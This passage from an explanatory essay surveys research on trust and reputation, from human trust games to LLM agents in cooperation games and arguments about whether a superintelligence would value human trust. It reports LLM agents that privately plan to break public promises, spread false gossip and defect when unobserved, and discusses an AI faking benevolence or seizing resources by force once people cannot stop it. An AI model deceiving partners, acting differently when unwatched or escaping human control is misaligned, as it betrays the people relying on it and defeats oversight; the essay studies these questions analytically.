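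In a 2010 experiment with the same linking game, Daniela Di Cagno and Emanuela Sciubba let recipients see who was sending the money, and recipients returned more after forming links. Together, the two experiments suggest that people treat their own connections better, not that well-connected people are more honest in general. Alberti and colleagues think returns fell in their experiment because recipients expected senders to concentrate their tokens on fewer people, and so were less impressed by the same gift. But no comparison group divided tokens twice without the linking game, so repetition may also have lowered returns. The linking game also gave players little chance to betray one another, and a sender might have learned more from watching 30 rounds of loans and repayments.

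### Trust and assurance

The social psychologist Toshio Yamagishi distinguished "trust", which is expecting good treatment because of the other person's character and intentions, from "assurance", which is expecting it because of that person's incentives. His example of assurance is a man with a device in his throat that will make him swallow a thousand needles if he lies. Other people can safely believe him, but they learn nothing about his honesty. A diamond dealer also has assurance if he expects to get his stones back because anyone who stole them would lose their family and livelihood.

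Yamagishi thought that assurance could keep people from learning to trust. In *Trust and Commitment in the United States and Japan* (1994), he and Midori Yamagishi reported that Americans trusted people in general more than Japanese people did, although many observers think of Japan as more close-knit. They attributed the difference to stable groups, whose members rely on the group to restrain one another and so have less need to judge strangers. Such people are safe within the group but miss good opportunities outside it.

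*Cooperation Beyond the Network* (Burt, Opper and Holm, 2021) found a similar pattern among Chinese businesses. It describes Zhu Jinhong, an entrepreneur who met an Italian businessman at a trade fair and decided to make stove-top coffee makers from his village's scrap aluminium. The Italian placed a small order without a formal contract. They had no shared acquaintance or court to protect them, but Zhu delivered good work, the Italian paid, and the business became China's largest producer of Italian-style coffee makers.

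To find out who takes such chances, the researchers surveyed the heads of 500 private companies around Shanghai. Each played a single round of a prisoner's dilemma with an unknown Chinese chief executive. Each player got 250 yuan if both cooperated and 100 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 400 and the other player got 50.

About 60 per cent of respondents with the most open networks cooperated, compared with about 40 per cent of those with the most closed. Among owners and managers of more profitable firms, the share fell from about 80 per cent with the most open networks to 20 per cent with the most closed, but there was no such relationship among the less profitable firms. Burt and colleagues suggest that success teaches people to rely on whatever network they already have. However, the survey covers a single point in time, so it can't rule out that wary people build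 closed networks. Either way, someone who is reliable among friends may not be reliable with strangers, so a stranger should be careful about relying on praise from within that person's network.

### Does good enforcement make honesty less valuable?

Karen Cook, Russell Hardin and Margaret Levi argued in *Cooperation Without Trust?* (2005) that modern societies depend on trust much less than people suppose. Laws, professional bodies and organisations let people deal with strangers. A patient can let an unfamiliar surgeon operate because hospitals check qualifications and courts hear complaints. Institutions can even put distrust to good use, as when auditors examine the accounts of a charity that everyone admires.

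If buyers can rely on the law, they have less reason to pay extra for a seller's good character. The sociologist Peter Kollock found a related effect in *The Emergence of Exchange Structures* (1994), which used laboratory markets based on the rice and rubber trades. Rice buyers could check quality on the spot, but rubber buyers could learn it only much later. Traders in the experiment gave more weight to reputation and formed more lasting partnerships when they could not check quality in advance. Deepak Malhotra and Keith Murnighan (2002) found that binding contracts made it harder to build trust, because people credited the contract rather than the partner for good behaviour.

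But the return to honesty does not fall steadily as enforcement gets stronger. Suppose that 40 per cent of trustees are honest by nature. As before, an honest trustee earns 10 and the trustor gains 10, while a trustee who cheats earns 25 and the trustor loses 10. If a court catches the cheat, however, the trustor still gains 10 and the cheat loses 5.

| Chance that the court catches a cheat | What trustors do | Honest trustee earns | Opportunist earns |
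|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Deal only with people they know to be honest | 10 | 0 |
| 33% | Deal with anyone | 10 | 15 |
| 60% | Deal with anyone | 10 | 10, because he no longer cheats |

With weak enforcement, trustors have to be choosy about whom they trust, so a trustee benefits from being known as honest. Moderate enforcement makes trustors willing to trust anyone but is too weak to stop opportunists, who then do better than honest people. With strong enforcement, opportunists and honest people earn the same.

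In *More Order with Less Law* (2001), Iris Bohnet, Bruno Frey and Steffen Huck modelled how enforcement affects trustworthiness and tested the model in the laboratory. They found that weak enforcement encouraged trustworthiness and moderate enforcement discouraged it. In their model, people's preferences change over time, and the more profitable disposition spreads.

Honest people can benefit even when the return to a reputation falls. An honest immigrant whom no bank believes would gain from a court that could make her promise credible. She would have less of an advantage over dishonest people than an established merchant has under weak enforcement, but she would get the loan. A reputation for benevolence keeps its value even where the law works well, because a contract can make a care home provide three meals a day but can't easily make the staff kind to the residents.

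### Who gets the value?

In the example of the ten merchants, a collective boycott cut the premium needed to keep an agent honest from 17 dinars to 1.7. If many agents are looking for work, the merchants keep the difference. The agents may still gain, because there might have been no trade at the higher premium. But closure can give most of the value of honesty to the people who rely on it, and leave the honest person with steady work at a modest wage.

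Some of the value of social capital goes to people who did nothing to create it. Coleman mentions a mother of six who moved from suburban Detroit to Jerusalem. She felt able to let her eight-year-old take the six-year-old across town on a bus, because adults there looked out for unaccompanied children. Those adults gave her something valuable and got little in return. Coleman thought people invest too little in social capital for this reason.

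Patrick Francois and Jan Zabojnik extended this idea to a whole economy in *Trust, Social Capital, and Economic Development* (2005). In their model, a society's social capital is the trustworthiness its members acquire through upbringing. Firms can use modern methods that depend on outside contractors only if enough contractors will keep their word even when they could profit by breaking it. Upbringing changes slowly, which may be one reason poor countries cannot simply copy production methods that worked in rich ones.

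By Coleman's rule, a firm that loses as much from a dishonest contractor as it gains from a reliable one will hire strangers only if more than half of contractors are reliable. In a country where only 40 per cent are reliable, an honest contractor gets no work from firms that don't know them. If 60 per cent are reliable, the honest majority makes it worthwhile to hire strangers, so a dishonest contractor gets as much work as an honest one.

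The best-known attempt to measure such benefits is *Does Social Capital Have an Economic Payoff?* (1997), by Stephen Knack and Philip Keefer. They compared 29 market economies and found that income per head grew about 0.8 percentage points a year faster where the share of people who said most others can be trusted was 10 points higher. Over twelve years, that would make a country about 10 per cent richer. Membership of clubs and associations, which Putnam had emphasised, had no clear connection with growth. Paul Zak and Knack (2001) also found, in a sample of 41 countries, that those with more trust grew faster.

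It is hard to know what caused what. Trusting others is less risky for people who are rich and have working courts, and Knack and Keefer found more trust in countries with higher, more equal incomes and more firmly restrained governments. Sjoerd Beugelsdijk and colleagues (2004) reanalysed both studies and found that the 1997 result was much more sensitive than the 2001 result to the choice of countries and control variables. The survey question may also mean different things in different countries. Jan Delhey, Kenneth Newton and Christian Welzel (2011) found that people in some countries, including China, seem to take "most people" to mean a narrower circle.

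In *Inherited Trust and Growth* (2010), Yann Algan and Pierre Cahuc tried to avoid reverse causation. They used the attitudes of Americans descended from immigrants to estimate how trusting people in the countries of origin had been when their ancestors left. Recent growth in Italy cannot have affected the attitudes an Italian family took to New York a century ago. They found that inherited trust had a substantial effect on income. The method assumes that families pass on attitudes largely intact and that the emigrants were reasonably typical of those who stayed.

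Even if trust makes countries richer, these studies do not show that honest individuals get richer. Slemrod and Katuscak's surveys found no general financial reward for honesty. A country can benefit greatly from its citizens' honesty even if each citizen would do slightly better by cheating.

### When close ties do harm

The sociologist Alejandro Portes complained that writers on social capital mostly listed its benefits. In *Social Capital: Its Origins and Applications in Modern Sociology* (1998), he described several kinds of harm that come from the close ties that produce those benefits.

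Groups whose members trust one another often exclude everyone else. When a few families control a building trade and hire through relatives, a skilled outsider never gets the chance to show he is reliable.

Members can also make excessive claims on one another. Portes cites the anthropologist Clifford Geertz, who saw relatives constantly asking successful business owners in Bali for jobs and loans. A generous owner is the most obvious person to ask, so her reputation for benevolence can cost her more than it brings in. If she lends money to ten cousins and only four repay her, she is owed many favours but may not be able to pay her suppliers.

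Close communities also demand conformity. Neighbours who would notice a fraud also notice other unusual behaviour, and Coleman concedes that strong norms can discourage useful innovation as well as crime. Portes adds that in some poor neighbourhoods, people who share a history of exclusion treat a member's success as a kind of desertion and press her not to try.

Finally, loyalty can help people commit crimes. Gangs and mafia families depend on members who keep their word to one another. Granovetter points out that kickbacks and rigged bids take teamwork, usually among people who already trust one another. Embezzlers also have to win an employer's trust before they can get at the accounts.

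In 1982 the owner of a diamond company was selling invoices for imaginary sales to a finance firm, with help from his accounting staff. When one of the staff agreed to give evidence to investigators, the owner hired a killer to murder her and her assistant. The three television technicians whose courage Robert Frank's reviewer described died in that attack. Investigators often break up such schemes by finding one member who will confess and name the others, so the people who run them have good reason to value loyalty and punish disloyalty.

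## Do AI agents gain from being trustworthy towards one another?

Companies are starting to let LLM agents, programs that act on their own using a large language model, bargain and trade with other companies' agents. A good record can benefit such an agent only if someone keeps the record, other agents act on it, and it stays attached to whoever was responsible for the conduct. The last condition can fail because an agent's owner can often rename it in a minute. A New York diamond dealer who swapped a stone could not easily take on a new identity, because his relatives and the members of his synagogue and club knew him.

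### From a record to a score

Falcone and Sapienza's simulated agents rated one another with the beta reputation formula, which Audun Jøsang and Roslan Ismail described in 2002. It adds one good and one bad outcome to an agent's record and takes the share of good ones, so an agent with 8 good outcomes and 2 bad ones scores (8 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 0.75. The score is the probability that the agent's next outcome will be good, assuming that every possible rate of good conduct was equally likely at the start. Short records therefore count for little. One good outcome gives a score of 0.67 rather than 1, while 80 good outcomes and 20 bad ones give 0.79, close to the agent's actual success rate of 0.8.

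Jøsang and Ismail also give older outcomes less weight. If each outcome counts nine tenths as much as the one after it, the agent with 8 good outcomes and 2 bad ones scores 0.79 if the bad ones came first and 0.66 if they came last. This makes it harder to rely on an old reputation. But the basic formula ignores the size of each deal. An agent that completes 50 honest sales of £1 scores 0.98, and a customer about to place an order for £10,000 can't tell from that score that all the sales were small.

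### A simulation in which trustworthiness pays

In *Limited-Trust in Social Network Games*, Murray, Garg and Nagi (2021) simulated agents that compete to be chosen as partners. Each agent has a trust level, which is the most it will give up in a single deal to increase the two parties' combined payoff. Suppose an agent can take 4 and leave its partner 2, or take 3 and leave its partner 4. It will choose the second option if its trust level is at least 1.

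In the main example, seven agents belong to a small network. In each round, every agent invites two of its neighbours to a deal with random payoffs and accepts every invitation it receives. When all the agents are selfish, they choose partners at random. If agent 7 alone raises its trust level to 0.01, all its neighbours prefer it, and it gets four invitations a round instead of about 2.8.

| Average payoff per round | All selfish | Only agent 7 slightly trustworthy | All with a trust level of 2 |
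|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 7 | 14.3 | 18.0 | 16.5 |
| Agent 5 | 13.1 | 11.5 | 14.7 |
| All seven agents | 12.0 | 12.0 | 13.7 |

When agent 7 is the only trustworthy agent, it earns over 25 per cent more, but the group gains nothing because agent 7 only takes invitations that would have gone to others. When every agent has a trust level of 2, the group earns 14.5 per cent more than when all are selfish, though agent 7 earns less than it did alone in being trustworthy.

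In another run, trust levels rose in equal steps from 0 for agent 1 to 4 for agent 7. Agent 1 received no invitations and earned 7.8, compared with 10.5 when everyone was selfish. But agent 4, with a trust level of 2, earned more than agent 7 (21.1 against 18.9). Both received four invitations a round, and agent 4 was willing to give up less in each deal. An agent gains from being more trustworthy than the rivals its neighbours could choose instead, but any trustworthiness beyond that may only reduce its earnings.

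These runs assume that agents know one another's trust levels exactly, that a difference of 0.01 is enough to win every invitation, and that no agent is too busy to accept. In other runs, where agents had to learn trust levels from past deals and could change their own, most or all became highly trustworthy. They became less trustworthy when opportunities were plentiful, because a selfish agent could still find partners.

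### Can a selfish program learn the value of a reputation?

Murray and colleagues gave their agents a rule for choosing partners, but the program that Lin and colleagues trained had to learn the value of a reputation from its own payoffs. The program is a small neural network, not an LLM, and it plays a donation game in which recipients rate donors and later donors can see the ratings.

Standard learning methods did badly at this. Giving reduces an agent's payoff immediately, while any reward comes later, from other agents, and depends on what those agents have heard. Agents trained with the methods that Lin and colleagues tried for comparison came to treat every partner the same way, and under at least two of those methods they gave almost nothing. The new method first builds a model of how the other agents give and rate, using only their public behaviour. It then uses the model to trace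 how a gift changes the learner's ratings, and how those ratings change what the learner receives.

With one partner who cooperated conditionally and another who never gave, the learner earned 99 per cent of a benchmark based on full cooperation. It earned 79 per cent when no pair met twice, so that generosity could be rewarded only through reputation. The learner itself therefore gained from being generous to the right partners, but it was trustworthy only when that raised its earnings. In a prisoner's dilemma with two partners who followed the stern judging norm, it also learned to exploit them when they were in good standing.

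### Gossip among language models

Zhu and colleagues tested their theory of gossip on eight LLMs. The agents had instructions to maximise their own long-term payoff in a donation game in which they never met the same partner twice. In one version, only the two players knew what the donor had done. In the other, before the next round, the recipient posted a public comment about the donor in one of five tones. The table gives the average return per agent, which would be 15.44 if everyone always gave.

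| Model | Without gossip | With gossip |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning mode | 0 | 15.44 |
| o4-mini | 0 | 15.11 |
| Kimi-K2 | 0 | 11.21 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0 | 10.71 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 5.55 | 15.23 |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0 | 14.45 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat mode | 0 | 14.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1.32 | 9.32 |

Zhu and colleagues class the first four as reasoning models, which are better at working through a problem before they answer. The results for Qwen3 and Gemini varied a lot from run to run.

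These averages show that gossip made the group richer, but not that generous agents did better than mean ones in the same group. Zhu and colleagues tested this more directly by adding two colluding agents that never gave, praised each other and spread false criticism of everyone else. With most of the models, the trustworthy agents earned more on average than the colluders. The trustworthy agents compared the gossip with their own experience, discounted the false reports and stopped helping the colluders.

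The agents' good conduct depended on the incentives. When the agents knew how many rounds there would be, the reasoning models mostly did not give, even with gossip. Some chat models kept giving against their own interests. Cooperation also fell when future payoffs counted for less.

The wording of the gossip mattered too. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the comments with a 0 or 1 without telling the agents what the numbers meant, cooperation dropped sharply. Even after learning that 1 was good, several models still did worse than they had with full comments.

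### When a good record earns little

Reputation worked much less well in a broader comparison. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six LLM agents, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the older GPT-4o, in four games: the prisoner's dilemma, a trust game, a three-player public goods game and the traveller's dilemma, in which each player gains by slightly undercutting the other's price. Every agent had instructions to maximise its own points.

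The researchers then added different arrangements to help the agents cooperate. In the table, 0 is what players earn when all defect and 1 is what they earn when all cooperate.

| Arrangement | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| None | 0.07 |
| New partner each round, whose record includes how earlier partners had behaved with others | 0.23 |
| New partner each round, with that partner's own record only | 0.32 |
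| Same partner each round | 0.59 |
| A mediator that can act for players who agree to it | 0.70 |
| Contracts that set payments between players | 0.80 |

In the arrangements with several rounds, each round had an 80 per cent chance of being followed by another, and players could see the previous three rounds. Tewolde and colleagues prove that selfish players could in principle sustain full cooperation under any of these arrangements, though the guarantee is weaker in the simpler reputation version. In practice, reputation did little to sustain cooperation. They note that an earlier experiment suggested that people, by contrast, tended to give more when the reward had to come from third parties.

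One reason may be that the agents did not reward good conduct. They cooperated less with a partner who had cooperated in the last round than with a partner who had no record. They did punish bad conduct, defecting 80 to 100 per cent of the time against a partner who had just defected. The comparison with partners who had no record may be slightly unfair to the agents, because records were blank only in the first round, and cooperation may have declined afterwards for other reasons. But the agents also cooperated more under the reputation arrangements when future rounds were less likely, which suggests that they did not understand the value of a reputation.

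With no arrangement in place, GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most games and scored −0.13, worse than if everyone had defected. The other five models almost always defected and scored between 0.09 and 0.14, partly because they benefited when GPT-4o cooperated.

Repeated play with the same partner gave a different result. Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which users kept switching to whichever model earned more, and the average payoff rose from 0.59 to 0.99. Models that could sustain cooperation therefore did better for themselves as well as for the group. The researchers could not run this simulation for reputation, because those players had no fixed partners, so they could not tell whether the more trustworthy models gained from their records.

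### What is a good score worth?

If agents respond to a partner's score, researchers can estimate what the partner gains. In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) had five small open models play single rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with strangers whose public scores ranged from −5 to +5. Each player got 3 points for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. If only one defected, the defector got 5 and the other got nothing.

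The three reasoning models were 53 percentage points more likely to cooperate with high-scoring partners than with low-scoring ones, and two models trained mainly to follow instructions were 37 points more likely. Jung and colleagues did not measure the partners' earnings, because the partners were invented, but the payoffs allow a rough comparison. Suppose one partner always cooperates and has a high score, while another always defects and has a low score. With a gap of 53 points, the cooperator earns more however often the models cooperate overall, but with a gap of 37 points, it earns more only if the models cooperate with low-scoring partners less than about 12 per cent of the time.

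Jung and colleagues also tested whether the models cooperated more when their own scores were at stake. When the models knew that future partners would see their choice, cooperation rose by 12 percentage points among the reasoning models and by 4 among the other two. When future partners would not see it, the reasoning models sometimes defected more against a partner with a perfect score of +5 than against one with +4, which suggests that a very good reputation can attract exploitation.

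A record may also count for less if the trustor distrusts the group its owner belongs to. Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, trained copies of one model, Qwen3-32B, on invented articles and reports about why people use AI assistants. Some copies read that users mostly want to help others, and other copies read that users mostly want to exploit them. Each copy then had $10 in a trust game and decided how much to send to a partner, knowing that the money would triple. These are the amounts sent after the copies saw ten of the partner's past exchanges:

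| Partner and record | Copies that read about helpful users | Copies that read about exploitative users |
|---|---|---|
| Person who returned plenty | about $8.60 | $7.30 |
| AI-assistant user who returned plenty | about $8.60 | $3.70 |
| Person who returned little | $4.30 | $0.08 |
| Random device that returned little | $5.40 | $7.20 |

The copies that had read about exploitative users sent an AI-assistant user only half as much as they sent another person with the same good record. That partner would lose money because of what the model had read about other people. These copies also sent far more to a device than to a person with the same bad record (last row), so they were not just less willing to part with money.

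Kumar and colleagues studied only the sender, so nobody actually earned anything by being trustworthy. But suppose that an honest person returns half of what arrives and an exploitative one keeps everything. With the suspicious copies, the honest person would keep about $11 and the exploiter 24 cents. With the kinder copies, each would keep $12.90. Forgiving trustors can thus wipe out the advantage of a good record. (The kinder copies were also inconsistent, since they sent nothing after three bad exchanges but $4.30 after ten.)

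### Agents that lie, and agents that believe them

In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had five agents play ten rounds of each of six games. In each round, each agent wrote a private plan, promised publicly what it would do, acted, and then rated the others' trustworthiness. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick.

In one of the games, five diners split a restaurant bill equally, and each orders a cheap or an expensive meal. Each gets 3 points if everyone orders the cheap meal and 2 if everyone orders the expensive one, but each diner does better with the expensive meal whatever the others order. GPT-5.2 agents playing among themselves went against their announcements 97 per cent of the time, and they had already planned most of the lies privately.

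The table shows what happened when one agent used a different model from the other four.

| The odd one out | The other four | Its average payoff | Their average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | GPT | 0.82 | 2.37 |
| Llama | Claude | 0.02 | 2.62 |
| Claude | GPT | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The Llama agent tended to order the cheap meal when the others said they would, but the others then ordered the expensive one. It did even worse when it spoke last, after hearing everyone else's announcement. The gap lasted all ten rounds.

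In mixed groups, the Llama agent lost because it trusted the others and cooperated with them, whether or not it was trustworthy itself, so its loss does not show that honesty cost it money. In all-Llama groups, the agents broke 98 per cent of their announcements, usually by announcing the expensive meal and ordering the cheap one. They still earned 2.99 each, because all of them cooperated.

The groups of Claude and GPT agents show that honesty can also bring no gain. In the first round, both models usually announced the cheap meal and ordered the expensive one. By about the fourth round, they were honestly announcing the expensive meal, and their average trust ratings had risen from about 1.3 to 4 out of 5, but their payoffs stayed at 2. They had become predictable but no more useful to one another, and the game did not let them leave or choose other partners. In the other games, mixing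 models made much less difference to payoffs, so Shi and colleagues warn against treating exploitation as a general rule.

### Cheap names

In all these experiments, each agent keeps the same identity, but in practice an agent's owner can replace a name that has a bad reputation, as an eBay seller can. Under the beta formula, an agent with 2 good outcomes and 5 bad ones scores 0.33, and a new name raises its score to 0.5.

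Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick analysed this problem in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001). If members can change their names freely, a community can protect itself by distrusting newcomers until they have proved themselves. Honest newcomers are distrusted too, but Friedman and Resnick found that no other arrangement does much better.

The repeated trust game shows how large newcomers' dues must be to deter cheating. As before, honesty earns 10 a round, one abuse earns 25, and the discount factor is 0.9. If trustors accept every new name at once, a cheat can earn 25 every round by changing names. If newcomers earn nothing in their first two rounds, cheating once and then starting again honestly is worth about 98, slightly less than the 100 from staying honest. But the same rule lowers the value of an honest newcomer's future earnings from 100 to 81. A fee of about 17 for each new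 name would also deter the cheat, and it wastes less because somebody receives the money.

Friedman and Resnick's other remedy was to give people names they couldn't replace. A trusted body would give each person only one name in a given community, and cryptography would keep that body from knowing which name belonged to whom.

The agents in *CoopEval* lacked this protection and even treated newcomers better than partners with a good record. In a market of such agents where traders could change their names at will, an agent would do best to take a new name after every deal.

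An owner can also create many names at once and have them praise one another. John Douceur called this a Sybil attack in 2002 and argued that it is almost always possible unless a central authority vouches for identities. If an agent with 8 good outcomes and 2 bad ones adds 90 fake good ones, its score rises from 0.75 to 0.97. One defence is to give more weight to reports from raters with good records, but fake raters can give one another good records. A better defence is to start from a few raters known to be genuine and count others only as far as those raters vouch for them.

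### Who bears the consequences?

Suppose that a travel firm's agent books 40 hotel rooms and cancels on the last day, although it had promised not to. The hotel could blame any of several parties:

- **The running copy** of the agent may exist for only a few minutes. If it cares only about its own payoffs, a bad score cannot deter it once its task is over.
- **The operator**, in this case the travel firm, gave the agent its instructions and will still be in business next year. It can lose customers or pay compensation, unless it can hide behind a new name.
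- **The model** is the same for every copy, so one copy's conduct is some evidence about the rest. But a bad score for the model would also hurt honest firms that use it.
- **The developer** can retrain the model and has a brand to protect, but it sees few of the deals and did not write the operator's instructions.

A reputation score shared by many operators gives each one only a weak incentive to be trustworthy. In the repeated trust game, cheating earns an extra 15 and puts future earnings worth 90 at risk. If 1,000 operators share one model's reputation and the loss falls equally on all of them, the one that cheats gains 15 and loses 0.09. Each operator therefore needs its own record. The developer needs one too, because only the developer can correct a fault that appears in every copy of the model.

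A model's name is also a poor guide to its conduct. In Shi and colleagues' study, groups of Claude agents never broke an announcement in a game where everyone's reward depended on the lowest effort any player made, but they broke 62 per cent of their announcements in a game where one player had to make a sacrifice or all would lose. Kumar and colleagues got very different behaviour from copies of a single model by giving them different texts to read. An update can cause a similar change while the name stays the same. A useful record would therefore need to list the version, the type of task and the operator, although dividing the evidence this finely leaves less of it for each score.

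### Proposals for agent identity

In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues proposed an identifier for each running instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session. Anyone about to deal with the instance could use the identifier to look up information such as its safety certificates or whom to contact if it malfunctions. They compared this to an aircraft's registration, which identifies a particular Boeing 747 but can also lead to information about other 747s. Chan and others had separately recommended activity logs so that investigators can reconstruct what an agent did.

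In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), Tobin South and colleagues proposed extending the login standards that websites already use so that an agent carries a signed credential. The credential would show which person or firm sent the agent and what it has permission to do. A hotel could then refuse agents whose operator it could not identify, and blame a travel firm for a promise its agent broke.

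A third proposal, ERC-8004, does without a central authority. This 2025 draft standard for the Ethereum blockchain provides public registries for agents' identities, feedback about them and independent checks of their work. ERC-8004 acknowledges that fake identities could inflate the feedback, and leaves it to others to filter the reports. An agent's identity is a token that its owner can transfer, so a dishonest buyer could acquire an honest agent's record. Tadelis found the same problem in the market for firms' names.

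These schemes could make agents easier to hold to account. But a good record can bring an agent more business only if other agents read it and respond sensibly, which the agents in *CoopEval* mostly failed to do.

### Build in trustworthiness, or reward it?

Some researchers would make trustworthiness one of an agent's goals rather than rely on incentives to produce it. The computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers argues in *AI and Society* that an agent that pursues only its own gain cannot reason about trust. He accepts that repeated games can produce cooperation among such agents, but considers the results fragile and dependent on implausible assumptions about what agents can remember and infer. He would include a reward for being trustworthy and a penalty for being untrustworthy in what the agent tries to maximise.

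Kuipers's example is a prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as Jung and colleagues used. Defecting against a cooperator yields 5, compared with 3 for cooperating, and defecting against a defector yields 1, compared with 0. If the built-in reward and penalty add up to more than 2, the agent will cooperate whatever its partner does. But if defecting against a cooperator yielded 50, the reward and penalty would have to total more than 47. Kuipers admits that his remedy is sensitive to the values chosen.

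Tewolde and colleagues argue for relying on incentives because built-in morality works only if developers and users choose to install it, and they may not if an immoral agent earns more. GPT-4o's losses in their one-off games illustrate this risk. In a simulated population where users moved to better-paying models, the more cooperative models disappeared. Mediators and contracts, by contrast, can sustain cooperation even among entirely selfish agents.

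Incentives to cooperate fail among AI agents in the same situations as among people, and built-in trustworthiness is most useful in those situations. Zhu and colleagues' reasoning models mostly stopped giving when they knew when the game would end, and Jung and colleagues' models cooperated less when nobody was watching. Kuipers adds that those who can trust a partner can plan without preparing for every possible betrayal.

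Like Frank's blusher, the agent benefits from a conscience only if others can recognise it. Its developer could publish test results, but Shi and colleagues' agents behaved so differently from game to game that a test in one setting may reveal little about another. A long record with the same partner is better evidence, and LLM agents also cooperated much more in repeated play with the same partner than when cooperation depended on reputation.

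An agent with a conscience can still protect itself from exploitation. It can keep every promise it makes and refuse to make one to a partner with a bad record. Kuipers wants agents to judge well whether others deserve trust, and to keep watching for betrayal after they decide to cooperate. GPT-4o lost money by cooperating with agents that nearly always defected, and Llama lost by acting on its partners' false announcements.

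## Would an AI far stronger than people still gain from their trust?

The agents in these experiments were about as powerful as their partners, and the experimenters could switch off any agent. Neither would be true of a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at almost everything. Nobody has built one, so the debate about whether it would value people's trust rests on arguments and simple models.

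### The hopeful argument

The argument applies even to an AI that cares about no one. Suppose its only final goal (what it wants for its own sake) is to make paperclips, an example that the philosopher Nick Bostrom made famous. It needs metal, electricity and computer chips. At first, people own the mines, run the power stations and decide which programs may use the data centres. An AI that pays its debts and keeps its word can get all this without conflict, and people who trust it will give it more and watch it less. The same is true of an AI that wants to prove theorems. Almost every goal takes resources, so almost any AI that depends on people has a reason to treat them well.

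The AI could gain from human work even if it did every job better. *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, by the economist Henry Thompson (2025), makes this point with the theory of comparative advantage. Suppose that in an hour the AI can produce either 100 kg of zinc or ten engineering designs. Making 20 kg of zinc itself then means giving up two designs. People who can't produce such designs at all might trade it that much zinc for one design, and both sides would gain.

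Thompson adds that a digital mind should be more patient than any human trader, because it has no natural lifespan and nearly all its payoffs lie in the future. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* is similarly hopeful. It argues that an AI whose goals differ from those its designers intended would most likely cooperate with people, avoid them or ignore them. But it bases this on how *mutually* powerful agents tend to end up coexisting, and a superintelligence might not face an equal.

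### Three routes to benevolence

In *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, Fox and Shulman (2010) considered three ways greater intelligence might make an AI kinder: it might have direct instrumental reasons to be kind, develop a lasting benevolent disposition, or value human welfare for its own sake. They concluded that people should not count on any of these unless designers deliberately build benevolence in.

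The hopeful argument relies on direct instrumental reasons. As Joshua Fox explains in *Benevolence*, an entry he edited for the website LessWrong, people often help one another because they expect a favour in return, want a good reputation, or live in a society that rewards cooperation and punishes misbehaviour. These reasons apply to an AI only while people are roughly as powerful as it is. An AI much more intelligent than people need not care about any reward or punishment they can deliver.

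In the repeated trust game, the trustee earned 10 a round by honouring trust, or 25 once by abusing it and nothing after that. A powerful AI that nobody trusted might still get some of what it wanted by taking it.

| What the AI earns per round when nobody trusts it | Lowest discount factor at which honouring trust pays |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.71 |
| 8 | 0.88 |
| 10 or more | none |

Once the AI can earn 10 a round by force, it gains nothing by being trustworthy, even if it is very patient. If it can foresee this, it also faces a version of the last-round problem, and people can infer little from its earlier good behaviour about what it will do afterwards.

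Cannon (2010), in *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?*, reports that Fox used people's treatment of animals, particularly horses, as an example in a talk on the subject. A farmer who needed a horse to pull his plough had good reason to keep it healthy, but once he bought a tractor, the horse was no longer useful to him.

Other powerful AIs might shun an AI that had cheated people, which would give it a reason not to cheat them. But they could reasonably think that how an AI treats people is weak evidence of how it would treat an equal. Today's LLM agents also make poor use of reputation, even when dealing with each other.

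An AI could stay kind after it lost these incentives and stopped needing anyone, if it had made itself truly and permanently benevolent while it was still weak. It might benefit from doing so for the same reason that Frank's selfish person might want a conscience. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, argue that an AI might want to change its own goals so that it could cooperate and bargain better. Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, expected almost all advanced systems to protect their goals from change, though he allowed for exceptions. For example, an AI that wants paperclips can foresee that it will make fewer of them if it starts to want something else.

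Whether an AI gains by binding itself to be benevolent depends on how powerful it expects to become. Suppose that binding itself would bring it extra cooperation worth 50, but would make it lose 1,000 if it later became strong enough to take whatever it liked. If it thinks there is a 4 per cent chance of becoming that strong, the expected loss is 40, so it gains overall by binding itself. At 10 per cent, the expected loss is 100, so it does better not to. The AIs that people most need to bind therefore have the least reason to agree. An AI would gain even more by faking the change, unless people could inspect its goals well enough to tell.

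The last possibility is that a sufficiently intelligent AI would come to value human welfare for its own sake. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) cites the observation that people became less violent and more inclusive as they advanced culturally and intellectually. It replies with Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. People who expect intelligence to bring benevolence reject that thesis, so it does not settle the matter. But human history is weak evidence for their view, because knowledge grew alongside trade and law, which also reward decent behaviour. It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from intelligence.

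Fox grants that people sometimes start helping others for a reward and end up caring about them, as Willer's respected contributors seem to have done. He thinks a powerful AI is unlikely to change in this way, because changing would make it less likely to achieve its existing goals. Cannon objects that people and even existing programs have competing goals that matter more in some situations than in others, and he doubts that a mind too rigid to revise its goals would count as superintelligent. His objection seems fair if Fox is assuming an AI with a single, well-defined goal to protect. An AI with competing goals might change a great deal, though not necessarily for the better.

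Dung argues in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?* that a superintelligence with final goals that are bad for humanity would usually keep them, however good its moral judgement. He rejects the objection that there are objective moral facts and that anyone who recognises them must feel some motivation to act on them, since a swindler can know that swindling is wrong and still swindle.

Cannon's best counterexample is the animal rights movement. Animals can't reward the people who campaign for them, so the campaigners presumably care about the animals themselves. But the campaigners could build on existing human sympathy, and societies with animal rights movements still have factory farms. An AI might start with no sympathy. Fox also argued in his talk that only a tiny share of the ways to arrange the atoms in the universe would let people survive. A goal chosen without regard to people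 is therefore unlikely to be compatible with their welfare.

### An AI that might lose

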